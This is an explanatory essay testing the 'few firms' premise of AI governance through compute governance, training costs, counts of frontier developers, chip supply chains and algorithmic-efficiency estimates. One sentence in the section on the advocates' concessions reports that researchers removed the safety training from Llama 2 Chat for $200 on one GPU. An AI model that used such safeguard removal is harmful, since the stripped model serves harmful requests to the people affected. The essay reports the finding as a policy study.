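# Is advanced AI still built by a few visible firms? How a founding premise of AI governance has held up

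## What the premise said and where it came from

The few-firms premise is the assumption that a small number of companies with very large computing resources will build the most advanced artificial intelligence, and that governments can therefore identify and regulate them. It spread in the late 2010s among researchers concerned with severe risks from AI. Governments have since based policies on it, including American restrictions on chip sales to China and reporting duties for developers who train unusually large models.

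A few years earlier, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had expected almost the opposite. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people, he asked how hard it would be for intelligence agencies to watch the projects that might build one. Bostrom wrote that projects that need a lot of physical capital, such as whole brain emulation (copying a human brain into software), would be easier to monitor. AI research would be harder to monitor because it "requires only a personal computer", and some of the theory would need only pen and paper. Carrigan quotes the passage at length in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*.

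How much this mattered depended on what the agency wanted. To keep track of the leading project, it could watch the several best-resourced ones. To stop all unauthorised work, it would have to watch far more widely, since small teams and individuals could also make some progress. Bostrom thought even this was manageable, because an agency could identify most of the capable people with a serious, long-standing interest in general AI. The surveillance he described targeted people rather than chips or large buildings.

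Bostrom also expected that once prestigious scientists believed superintelligence was close, a state might nationalise a promising project or outlaw civilian work. Carrigan finds this politically naive, not least because it seems to assume that technology firms are not already tied to the national security apparatus. This criticism concerns what governments would be willing and able to do to a company they had found, not whether they could find it.

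### How training came to need a data centre

Bostrom's description of the hardware more or less matched the field at the time. To see why, the reader needs a few terms. Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network does well on its training data. The developer ends up with a final set of weights, and anyone who has a copy can run and modify the model. Inference is running a finished model to get answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of the kind computers do with decimal numbers.

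OpenAI's *AI and compute*, an analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in May 2018, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown about sevenfold.

The series starts with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a 2012 contest by a wide margin and turned the field towards neural networks. Its makers trained it in five to six days on two graphics cards of a type sold for gaming. The full write-up of the analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, includes the arithmetic:

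1.2 million images × 90 passes through the data × 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps × 2 operations per step × 3 ≈ 5 × 10^17 FLOP

The final factor of 3 covers the forward pass, which produces the network's prediction, and the backward pass, which takes more computation and calculates how to correct the weights. An enthusiast could have done this training at home. Until 2014 most notable results needed between one and eight such processors, and until 2016 the large ones needed ten to a hundred. Then researchers found ways to spread a single training run over many more chips, and new specialised hardware helped.

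Faster chips explain only part of the growth. Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of it to researchers using more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. This matters for the premise because growth that comes from spending excludes people without the money. Later estimates of the pace were lower, but the explanation stayed the same. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites data showing a doubling roughly every six months, or a 350-million-fold rise in 13 years. The computation a dollar could buy doubled only every two to two and a half years, with money and larger clusters making up the difference. The paper's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about 40 million times AlexNet's.

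In 2018, though, the idea that only a few organisations could afford to train frontier models was still a projection. Amodei and Hernandez believed that the hardware for the largest training runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, which many organisations could have afforded. They also listed important results that had needed very little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which used roughly sixteen times AlexNet's compute. Google's translation system of the same era used nearly 900 times as much compute as the transformer. Bostrom's personal computer was therefore still relevant, because a good idea could still be developed with little compute, even though training the largest models with it had become expensive.

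OpenAI also did not propose regulating anyone through their chips. It advised starting work on safety and malicious use, and considering more funding for academic research because some of it was becoming expensive. But its analysis did contain a basis for a regulatory argument, which was that of the three drivers of AI progress, algorithms and data are difficult to track, while compute is "unusually quantifiable".

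### Hardware as a place to intervene

Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had made the regulatory argument two months earlier. Hwang wrote that hardware and its production are more centralised, easier to monitor and less able to evade control than software and data. Export controls, trade policy and industrial subsidies already gave governments the tools to regulate them.

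Hwang's reasoning differs from the later premise in that it requires only a small number of chipmakers, however many developers there are. Many bodies were then drafting ethical principles for AI developers. Hwang expected these principles to become harder to enforce as more people became able to use the technology, which would make control over hardware more important.

Hwang expected consolidation among developers. Some new methods let a developer substitute computation for data. For example, a system could learn a game by playing against itself, or learn to move a robot arm in simulation. That would favour companies such as Google and Facebook, which already owned a lot of computing power, over firms whose advantage was a good dataset. Hwang added that the control hardware gave regulators might not last. Techniques for learning from a handful of examples could reduce the need for compute,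 and anxiety about access to chips could speed up their development.

The other founding document of 2018 is more tentative still. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), which set out a research agenda for the new field, treats the premise as an open question. It lists compute as one plausible key input alongside talent, data, insight and money. It leaves researchers to establish who the main organisations and countries are, and how easily a newcomer could enter or leapfrog the leaders. A reader could still easily take the whole premise from the opening hypothetical, in which a leading lab concludes that one big push could bring superhuman abilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months.

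Dafoe describes a mechanism that could keep the number of leading firms small. Better AI attracts customers, customers supply data, and data improves the AI. Meanwhile, development costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs very little. If those trends continued, they could produce an international oligopoly in which a few firms capture most of the value. Dafoe's undated lecture slides, *Governing the AI Revolution*, go further and raise the prospect of "natural global monopolies", though this claim is also conditional.

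In those years, no one could assume that the leaders would keep their advances to themselves, either. Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* observed that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, and that all four companies had released software platforms that others could build on. Software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Dafoe likewise described basic AI research as open, and suggested that in a dangerous race it might be better if the leaders took steps to stop their capabilities from spreading.

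### The case for governing compute

By 2024 the scattered suggestions had become a detailed position, which Sastry and colleagues stated most fully. Their paper is about compute governance, which means governing AI by controlling or measuring computing hardware. Its nineteen authors came from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, and they credited Hwang as one of the first to see the point.

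The case rests on two claims. The first is that compute matters for frontier models, defined as those at or near the highest general ability available at the time. This claim relies on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase compute, data and model size. The second claim, supported by four reasons, is that governments can regulate compute.

Compute is detectable because a large AI cluster holds tens of thousands of chips, draws as much power as tens of thousands of American homes, and sits in a building that can cover several football fields. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, whereas a published algorithm can't be taken back. The American government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Compute is also quantifiable, since officials can count chips and look up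 how many operations each performs per second. Finally, its supply chain is highly concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors that data centres use.

Sastry and colleagues scored compute against the other ingredients of AI, and against the finished model, on each property. Compute came out high on all four, and nothing else scored high on excludability. The scores on the other three were:

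| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These are judgements rather than measurements. The last column is notable because few organisations can produce a frontier model, but once one exists, a copy of it is hard to detect.

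Control over compute would give governments three capacities. Visibility means knowing who is developing advanced AI and how, for instance by requiring cloud companies to report very large training jobs. Allocation means influencing who gets to build what, as when a government subsidises computing time for universities or for defensive research. Enforcement means ensuring that rules are followed. The more drastic enforcement ideas include chips that cannot be linked into large clusters without permission and chips that a regulator can switch off remotely. The authors presented these as options and disagreed about which would be desirable.

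Most industries face rules on the products they sell, but the case for regulating AI earlier rests on how little hardware it takes to run a model that somebody else has trained. Most AI computing goes on inference, because so many people use the products, but a single copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, and smaller models run on a laptop. A closed model is available only through a service run by the developer or a partner, so governments can hold that operator responsible. An open-weight model may have thousands of operators, because anybody can download its weights. Thieves can also turn a closed model into something like an open-weight one by stealing its weights. Sastry and colleagues concluded that rules on deployment would not be enough against the most severe risks, and that governments also had to act earlier, while the model was still in a large, conspicuous building.

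### What its advocates conceded

They acknowledged the premise's weak points. Each year, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, and better chips make each operation cheaper. Training might also become practical across many scattered sites or on linked gaming processors, which would make it much harder to detect.

Their reply to the first of these problems is the most important passage in the paper for judging the premise. They argue that the compute needed for a particular level of ability, such as GPT-4's, will fall, while the compute needed to be at the frontier will rise. As long as more compute produces more ability, a small number of actors will probably build the most capable models, and regulators can reach those actors through their hardware. This is a good defence of the premise if what matters is who has the best model, but a much weaker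 one if the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, because others will reach that level after the leaders do, and at lower cost.

Some dangerous abilities may never need much compute, and compute governance can do little about them. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took less than 10^23 operations to train, over a hundred times fewer than GPT-4. A specialised biological model of that size could be harmful yet fall well below any limit designed for chatbots. Compute governance can also do little about changes made after training, which can take even less compute. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used one graphics processor to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The model then complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

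The objection about centralised power differs from the others because it would get stronger if the policy worked. An authority that can see and ration computing power can abuse it, and incumbents may capture the regulator to keep out competitors. A remote off switch could also attract hackers. Critics of licensing had already made several of these points, and Sastry and colleagues accepted them as serious. Their main safeguard was to limit controls to industrial-scale computing. They estimated that data-centre AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips manufactured in 2022, and that renting enough cloud capacity for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, more than any consumer, university lab or start-up could afford. (The $100 million figure looks low. The chip speed and rental price they give imply something closer to $500 million, and $100 million would pay for a run the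 size of GPT-4's.) But they also acknowledged that if governments leave ordinary hardware alone, more and more risky abilities will in time run on it.

### Five claims in one

People tend to accept or reject the few-firms premise as a whole. It is easier to test in parts, and it has at least five:

- Cost: building a frontier model is very expensive.
- Number: few organisations can pay for one. (Sastry and colleagues counted "tens" of organisations at the frontier, so "few" has always been elastic.)
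- Visibility: governments can find these organisations and learn what they are training.
- Containment: new abilities stay with the organisations that built them, at least for long enough to matter.
- Reach: the governments that want rules have power over the organisations concerned.

The claims support one another, but any of them can fail while others hold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes papers about its models and puts the weights online, so officials in Washington can easily find it, but the 2023 executive order that required US companies to report their largest training runs gave those officials no way to make DeepSeek do the same. Containment failed with Llama 2, because Meta, a well-known American company with a very large budget, trained the model and then gave its weights away.

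Different strategies also depend on different claims, so the failure of one claim need not undermine every strategy. Export controls on chips depend above all on cost, since denying a rival hardware achieves little if frontier models don't require much of it. They also depend on reach, though over the chip supply chain rather than the rival's laboratories, and they lose some of their value if containment fails and the rival can download models it could not have trained. Compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply, assume that expensive models are the ones worth worrying about, that regulators can find out how much compute a developer used, and that the developer is under their jurisdiction.

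Voluntary commitments by companies depend on there being few developers. Half a dozen chief executives can agree on safety tests and notice when one of them cheats. It is hard to imagine two hundred doing the same, or the agreement achieving much if companies outside it were just as capable. Keeping model weights closed, which is meant to contain the technology, also depends on there being few developers, though less obviously, because each additional developer at the frontier could publish its weights or have them stolen.

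The remaining strategy is the least demanding because it needs containment to hold only for a while, though it is hard to know how long. It assumes that abilities will spread, and has the leading developers help everyone else prepare before they do. Sastry and colleagues recommended a version of it. They expected progress in hardware and software to make many of their own proposals less effective, so they urged society to use the compute it could still govern to build defences against compute beyond its control.

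## How many developers are at the frontier and what it costs to stay there

The claims about cost and the number of developers are the easiest of the five to check, because companies disclose some of their spending and anyone can compare the models they release. The two claims are linked, since few organisations will build a frontier model if few can raise the money. Cost alone doesn't determine how many developers there are, though. No university could pay for a $500 million model, but hundreds of companies could if they expected to earn the money back.

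### Why scale leaves few leaders

A developer pays to train a model before selling it, and the cost doesn't depend on how many customers the model attracts. The firm with the most customers can therefore spread that cost most thinly. Dafoe's 2018 argument that AI would tend toward oligopoly relied on this, but also on the assumption that serving one more customer would cost very little, which has held up less well. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, reports that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and about half to serve users. Size is still an advantage, but a smaller one than in ordinary software.

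Frontier models also lose their value quickly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found in mid-2026 that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, had lasted a little over three months. Prices fall quickly too. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released a month after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came within one point of it on Artificial Analysis' own index and cost $1.04 per test task, compared with $2.75 for Fable. A developer that skips a generation is soon selling an outdated product, so it has to start paying for the next model while the current one is new.

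Revenue helps to pay for that next model. In the first five months of 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew about fivefold, to more than $47 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But revenue has not covered all the costs. Projections for 2025 that Epoch AI drew from press reports had Anthropic losing $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion. Much of customers' contribution is indirect, because their spending persuades investors to lend.

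### What one run costs, and what surrounds it

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford, forecast that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. By July 2026 the most expensive run on record had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's data. Tenfold growth in a little over three years means the cost roughly doubled every year. At that pace, the largest run would reach $1 billion in mid-2027 if the mid-2026 record was $500 million, or in 2028 if it was $250 million.

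The true maximum may already be higher. Leading developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, and Epoch AI labels its training estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 "speculative". Poleg's figures include only the cost of the energy and the share of the chips' working life that each run uses, but a developer needs access to a cluster worth far more than that.

The final training run is a small part of the expense. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for its released models. The rest paid for experiments, basic research and the production of artificial training data. Leading therefore costs more than the headline figures for training runs, while following costs less, since a competitor who learns which experiments worked can skip most of them.

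Company budgets support this. Voronoi, a site for data graphics, put Anthropic's total spending at $9.7 billion, compared with about $0.3 billion each for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute alone, while Z.ai spent $0.18 billion. Yet in June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored about as well on the ECI as Google's best model had seven months earlier. Z.ai's budget has probably grown since those accounts, but hardly to Anthropic's level. The cost claim therefore holds for a developer that wants to be first, but staying some months behind costs far less, partly because a given level of ability gets cheaper to build every year.

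### Counting the frontier

The number of frontier developers depends on how far behind the leader a developer can be and still qualify. One workable rule is to count every developer whose best released model scores within a set number of ECI points of the top released model. Three points is roughly the index's downward margin of error. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

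A narrow rule counts one frontier developer in 2023, because no rival overtook GPT-4 for about a year. By February 2025, the top models included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3-mini and xAI's Grok-3 mini, which scored within a point of one another. The table applies the rule to Epoch AI's scores for two later dates and to the October scores in Mantell and Stewart (2026), published in *The Epoch Brief*. "At least" marks counts for which some followers' scores are missing.

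| Date | Top score | Within 3 points | Within 5 points | Within 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | 147 (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | At least 5 |
| Mid-June 2026 | 161 (OpenAI) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Late October 2026 | 169 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 3 | At least 3 | At least 3 |

OpenAI and Google led in June 2025, with Anthropic four points behind and DeepSeek and xAI five or six. A year later Anthropic had drawn level with OpenAI, while Google and Meta were six or seven points behind. The count for June 2026 depends heavily on the cutoff. An eight-point cutoff gives four developers, but a ten-point cutoff gives seven, because three Chinese developers, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, were just over eight points behind. A cutoff of twelve and a half points adds DeepSeek and xAI, making nine. All nine scored higher than the index's leader had a year earlier.

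The narrow count changes from month to month. In October 2026, Google came back within three points of the leaders with Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 166. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then moved to the top of the index, as Hong (2026) reported in an Epoch AI article on how well the two models handle real work. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174. That left Argon eight points behind less than a month after its public release. Google has since released newer versions of Gemini 4. Epoch AI also revises its scores. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, and by late October the gap was three. Under a three-point rule, a revision of that size can add or remove a developer.

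A different index can change which developers qualify. In mid-July 2026 Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's best model at 60, OpenAI's at 59, Moonshot's at 57 and SpaceXAI's at 54, with Z.ai and Meta both at 51. It counted any lab with a model above 50 as being at the frontier, and reported that the number had grown from two to six in six weeks. Google was not among the six, although the ECI had placed it third in June. A fixed threshold also includes more developers as the whole field improves. Counting only developers within three points of the leader would give three on the same figures, one of them Chinese. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB* test of tax work, Meta and SpaceXAI scored above both OpenAI and Google, though even the top model, from Anthropic, passed only about 11% of attempts.

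Developers have entered the frontier, dropped out and returned. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, tied for the top of the ECI in July 2025. By the following April, xAI's best model was twelve points behind. The company, by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic. But it kept part of a second site, and in July 2026, under the name SpaceXAI, it came back with Grok 4.5. Meta used to supply the best-known open-weight models, the Llama series. It returned to contention in April 2026 with Muse Spark, a closed model. Reaching the frontier evidently takes money, but money is not enough. Amazon, the largest investor in data centres, has never reached the top. Its Ergo was the best American open-weight model in December 2026, when Sebastian Raschka put it about six months behind the best closed ones.

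*Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) counted four substantive providers of closed models in February and described the open-weight market as far more populated. Customers in the open-weight market concentrate on a few of the most successful models, and Lambert expected many small and mid-sized developers to move into niches or change business. Even so, a government that wanted to deal with everyone capable of training a useful model would have to deal with many more developers than one concerned only with the leaders.

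On these measures, "few" describes the top of the field well. Two or three companies lead at any one time, and six to nine are close enough to matter. This is fewer than the "tens" of organisations Sastry and colleagues had in mind in 2024, but no single government can deal with all of them alone, because several of the followers are Chinese.

### Chips, clouds and models

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. They rent computing from cloud companies. Those companies buy chips from a handful of designers, which depend on a few manufacturers. Concentration differs at each stage and is greatest among the manufacturers.

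Chip manufacturing still depends on TSMC and ASML, the near-monopolies that Sastry and colleagues described. In 2025 the tightest shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chip design has opened up somewhat, so Nvidia's dominance is less secure than TSMC's or ASML's. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* lists Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei as the designers that Epoch AI tracks. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of Google's chips, which it develops with Broadcom, doubled to the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

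Large cloud companies own a growing share of AI compute. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, mostly in chips it designed itself. These companies are also spending heavily to add more. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025. Fortune reported in October that for 2026 Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The upper figures add up to $740 billion, close to the expected total of $745 billion that Morales (2026) had reported in July in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*.

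Those sums pay for more than frontier models. A large part of the equipment serves other cloud customers or runs the systems that choose advertisements and social media posts. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business.

Model developers hold a smaller share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates have wide uncertainty ranges, with DeepMind's running from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100 equivalents were in operation worldwide, so the five developers' combined 6.1 million would be 38%. If chips took six months to install after sale rather than three,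 only 12 million would have been running, and the share would be about half.

Companies at these different stages do business with one another even when they compete. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies many of its chips, and has promised to cover part of the rent on Anthropic's new data centres if the tenant stops paying. SpaceXAI rents computing to both companies. A rule that applied only to the cloud companies would therefore affect nearly everything OpenAI and Anthropic do. Hwang expected hardware to give governments this kind of indirect control.

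### Does advanced AI come from an ecosystem?

Some critics think counting firms is the wrong exercise. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* (2025) argues that, even if progress is rapid, it is misleading to picture one company building artificial general intelligence and a small number of people making the decisions, as forecasts often do.

The compute figures give the objection some support. More than half of the world's AI computing was probably outside the five leading developers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI suggests that this computing went to smaller language-model companies, to running open-weight models, and to work in fields such as biology, robotics and video. The leaders also rely on other companies' chips and buildings and on borrowed money. None of them has stayed in front for long since GPT-4 came out in 2023, which gives little reason to expect a single company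 to pull away and keep its lead.

The few-firms premise never required a single company, and it can hold in an industry with many participants as long as a small number of firms do the part that regulators care about. The remaining compute is divided among many projects, and a cluster that recommends videos doesn't contribute to a frontier model unless its owner repurposes it. The ecosystem also depends on five cloud companies and even fewer manufacturers. The objection is right about where the inputs come from, but it is weaker evidence that the most capable models come from many places, since two or three developers have been at the top of the ECI each time.

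The leaders' share of compute may be growing as well. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the world's compute, and that theirs keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples. They would then have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Epoch AI calls this calculation naive, and doubts that the two companies could keep up this growth once they could no longer take a larger share of the world's compute. Investment in data centres and chips, already approaching $1 trillion a year, would then have to more than double annually.

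### If the money becomes scarcer

Until the autumn of 2026, lenders seemed willing to support that growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (August 2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion, including $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic would lease for five years. Broadcom agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and most of that $30 billion carried 5.75% interest. Lenders wanted 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion, which had no such guarantee and would be repaid last. Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

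Shares in chip companies then lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Reuters linked the sell-off to worries about financing and the returns on AI spending. In December, Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been roughly flat for two months at about $50 billion.

A shortage of money could weaken the cost claim in two ways, though it would not by itself make a frontier model cheaper to build. If the leaders' budgets grew more slowly, followers would find it easier to keep up. And if data centres stood half empty, chip rents would fall, after rising by about 30% earlier in 2026, and training a large model on rented equipment would become cheaper.

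A long slump would probably reduce the number of firms at the frontier. Google and Meta can draw on advertising profits, although their building programmes now consume much of what they earn. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and on guarantees from suppliers, which are worth less if the suppliers are in trouble too. A slump would be more likely to lead to a cloud company taking over one of these two than to a new rival reaching the frontier.

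## Why a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper to build

The cost of the most expensive training run roughly doubles each year, while the cost of matching any particular older model falls. Better training methods and cheaper chips cause both trends. They let a small developer reproduce an older result on its existing budget, and a large developer can put the same saving towards a model that nobody has built before.

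*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that in 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5, a nearly fourfold fall each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price.

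### The access effect and the performance effect

The model that Pilz and colleagues use has two steps. A developer invests i dollars and gets b operations, so b = f_h(i), where f_h depends on the hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a represents algorithmic efficiency, or how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Together:

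p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions improve over time, so a fixed level of performance requires less investment and more developers can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed investment also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

They illustrate this with three actors: a large investor trying to advance the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. Each spends a constant amount and has access to the same methods. At the start, none of them can train a model with some ability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one first, then the company, and finally the individual. By then the large investor's newest models are far beyond X.

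Suppose the three budgets in the example are $100 million, $1 million and $10,000. If the cost of a fixed ability falls threefold a year, the company reaches X about four years after the large investor, and the individual after about eight. If the cost falls tenfold a year, the delays are two and four years. In both cases the large investor discovers new abilities first, including dangerous ones, but a faster fall in cost leaves everybody else less time to prepare.

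Pilz and colleagues then relax their assumptions, and most of the changes favour the leaders. Leaders' budgets have grown rather than stayed constant, with AI companies' investment rising thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. Leaders also keep their best methods to themselves. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Some leaders also design their own chips, which probably cost them less than an outsider would pay.

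If a leader publishes its model's weights, followers don't need to train anything. Followers can also catch up on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a richer developer gains nothing by spending more on that task. A ceiling doesn't help followers in contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, where a slightly better model may win most of the rewards.

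### Estimating the compute behind a model

To measure how quickly costs fall, researchers need to know how much compute went into each model. Developers of open-weight models often publish enough for a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters (the weights the model uses for each piece of text) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 is counted as in the AlexNet estimate, with 2 operations for each active weight and token, times 3 for the forward and backward passes. The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a small part of the network.

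*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an open-weight model from Moonshot, gives both figures. K2 has 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about a seventh of the compute that went into GPT-4. The formula covers the initial training on a large body of text (pre-training). It leaves out all the earlier experiments and the later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

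Kimi K3, which followed in July 2026, is much larger. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives a total of 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 104 billion active parameters, about twice the roughly 50 billion that the blogger thezvi had guessed in *On Kimi K3*. The compute estimate also depends on how much training data Moonshot used. If it used as many tokens as for K2, training took about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If it kept the same ratio of tokens to active parameters, training took 50 trillion tokens and about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. K3 therefore probably took between half and one and a half times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out three years earlier.

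### What DeepSeek's $6 million paid for

The best-known figure for a follower's costs is much less informative. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons at length before it answers, as OpenAI's o1 does. Commentators reported that it cost about $6 million, and some concluded that American developers had been wasting money.

The $6 million was for training V3, the model that DeepSeek turned into R1. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying about 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The figure covered one successful training run and left out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the research and failed experiments that led to the design. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 through further training at $294,000, again for chip time alone.

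As thezvi points out, people were comparing this one item with the entire budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's research and development compute for 2024 cost more than 800 times DeepSeek's figure, but only about a tenth of that money went on final training runs. The difference between single models is much smaller. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at 4 × 10^24 FLOP and o1, speculatively, at 4 × 10^25. A tenfold saving is still large, and the rest of this section partly covers where savings of that size come from.

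Models close behind the frontier aren't always cheap for customers either. R1 became famous partly for its low price, but Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), which compares the two launches, says K3 "was not priced as a discount substitute".

### How quickly the cost falls

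If a model costs C₀ to train today and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then matching it after t years costs:

C₀ / g^t

At g = 3, a $100 million model costs about $11 million to match after two years. Until recently, the usual estimate of g was close to 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three figures that roughly agree. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, which is equivalent to g = 2.8. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year, and a study of open models found about threefold.

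More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put many benchmarks on a single scale so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test. Their main method gives a sixfold gain each year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the literature and arrived at a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* got its number by taking a range of ability levels and finding the cheapest models to reach each one over time. The choice of estimate matters a great deal after only two years:

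| Estimate | Yearly gain (g) | Cost of matching a $100 million model after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Illustrative, and close to older estimates | 3 | $11 million |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | $2.8 million |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | $1 million |
| Epoch AI, low end of range | 2 | $25 million |
| Epoch AI, high end of range | 50 | $40,000 |
| MIRI | 60 | $28,000 |

These figures include only savings in compute. If the computation a dollar buys also doubled every two years, as it did for most of the 2010s, the amounts in the last column would halve again. That rate may be too optimistic for 2026, when chip rents rose for part of the year.

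More exact estimates are hard to make because few developers publish their training compute, so the trend lines often run through only a handful of models. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, with around a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved fivefold every month, it would improve more than 200 million-fold in a year. More likely, xAI used its chips poorly or one of the compute estimates is wrong.

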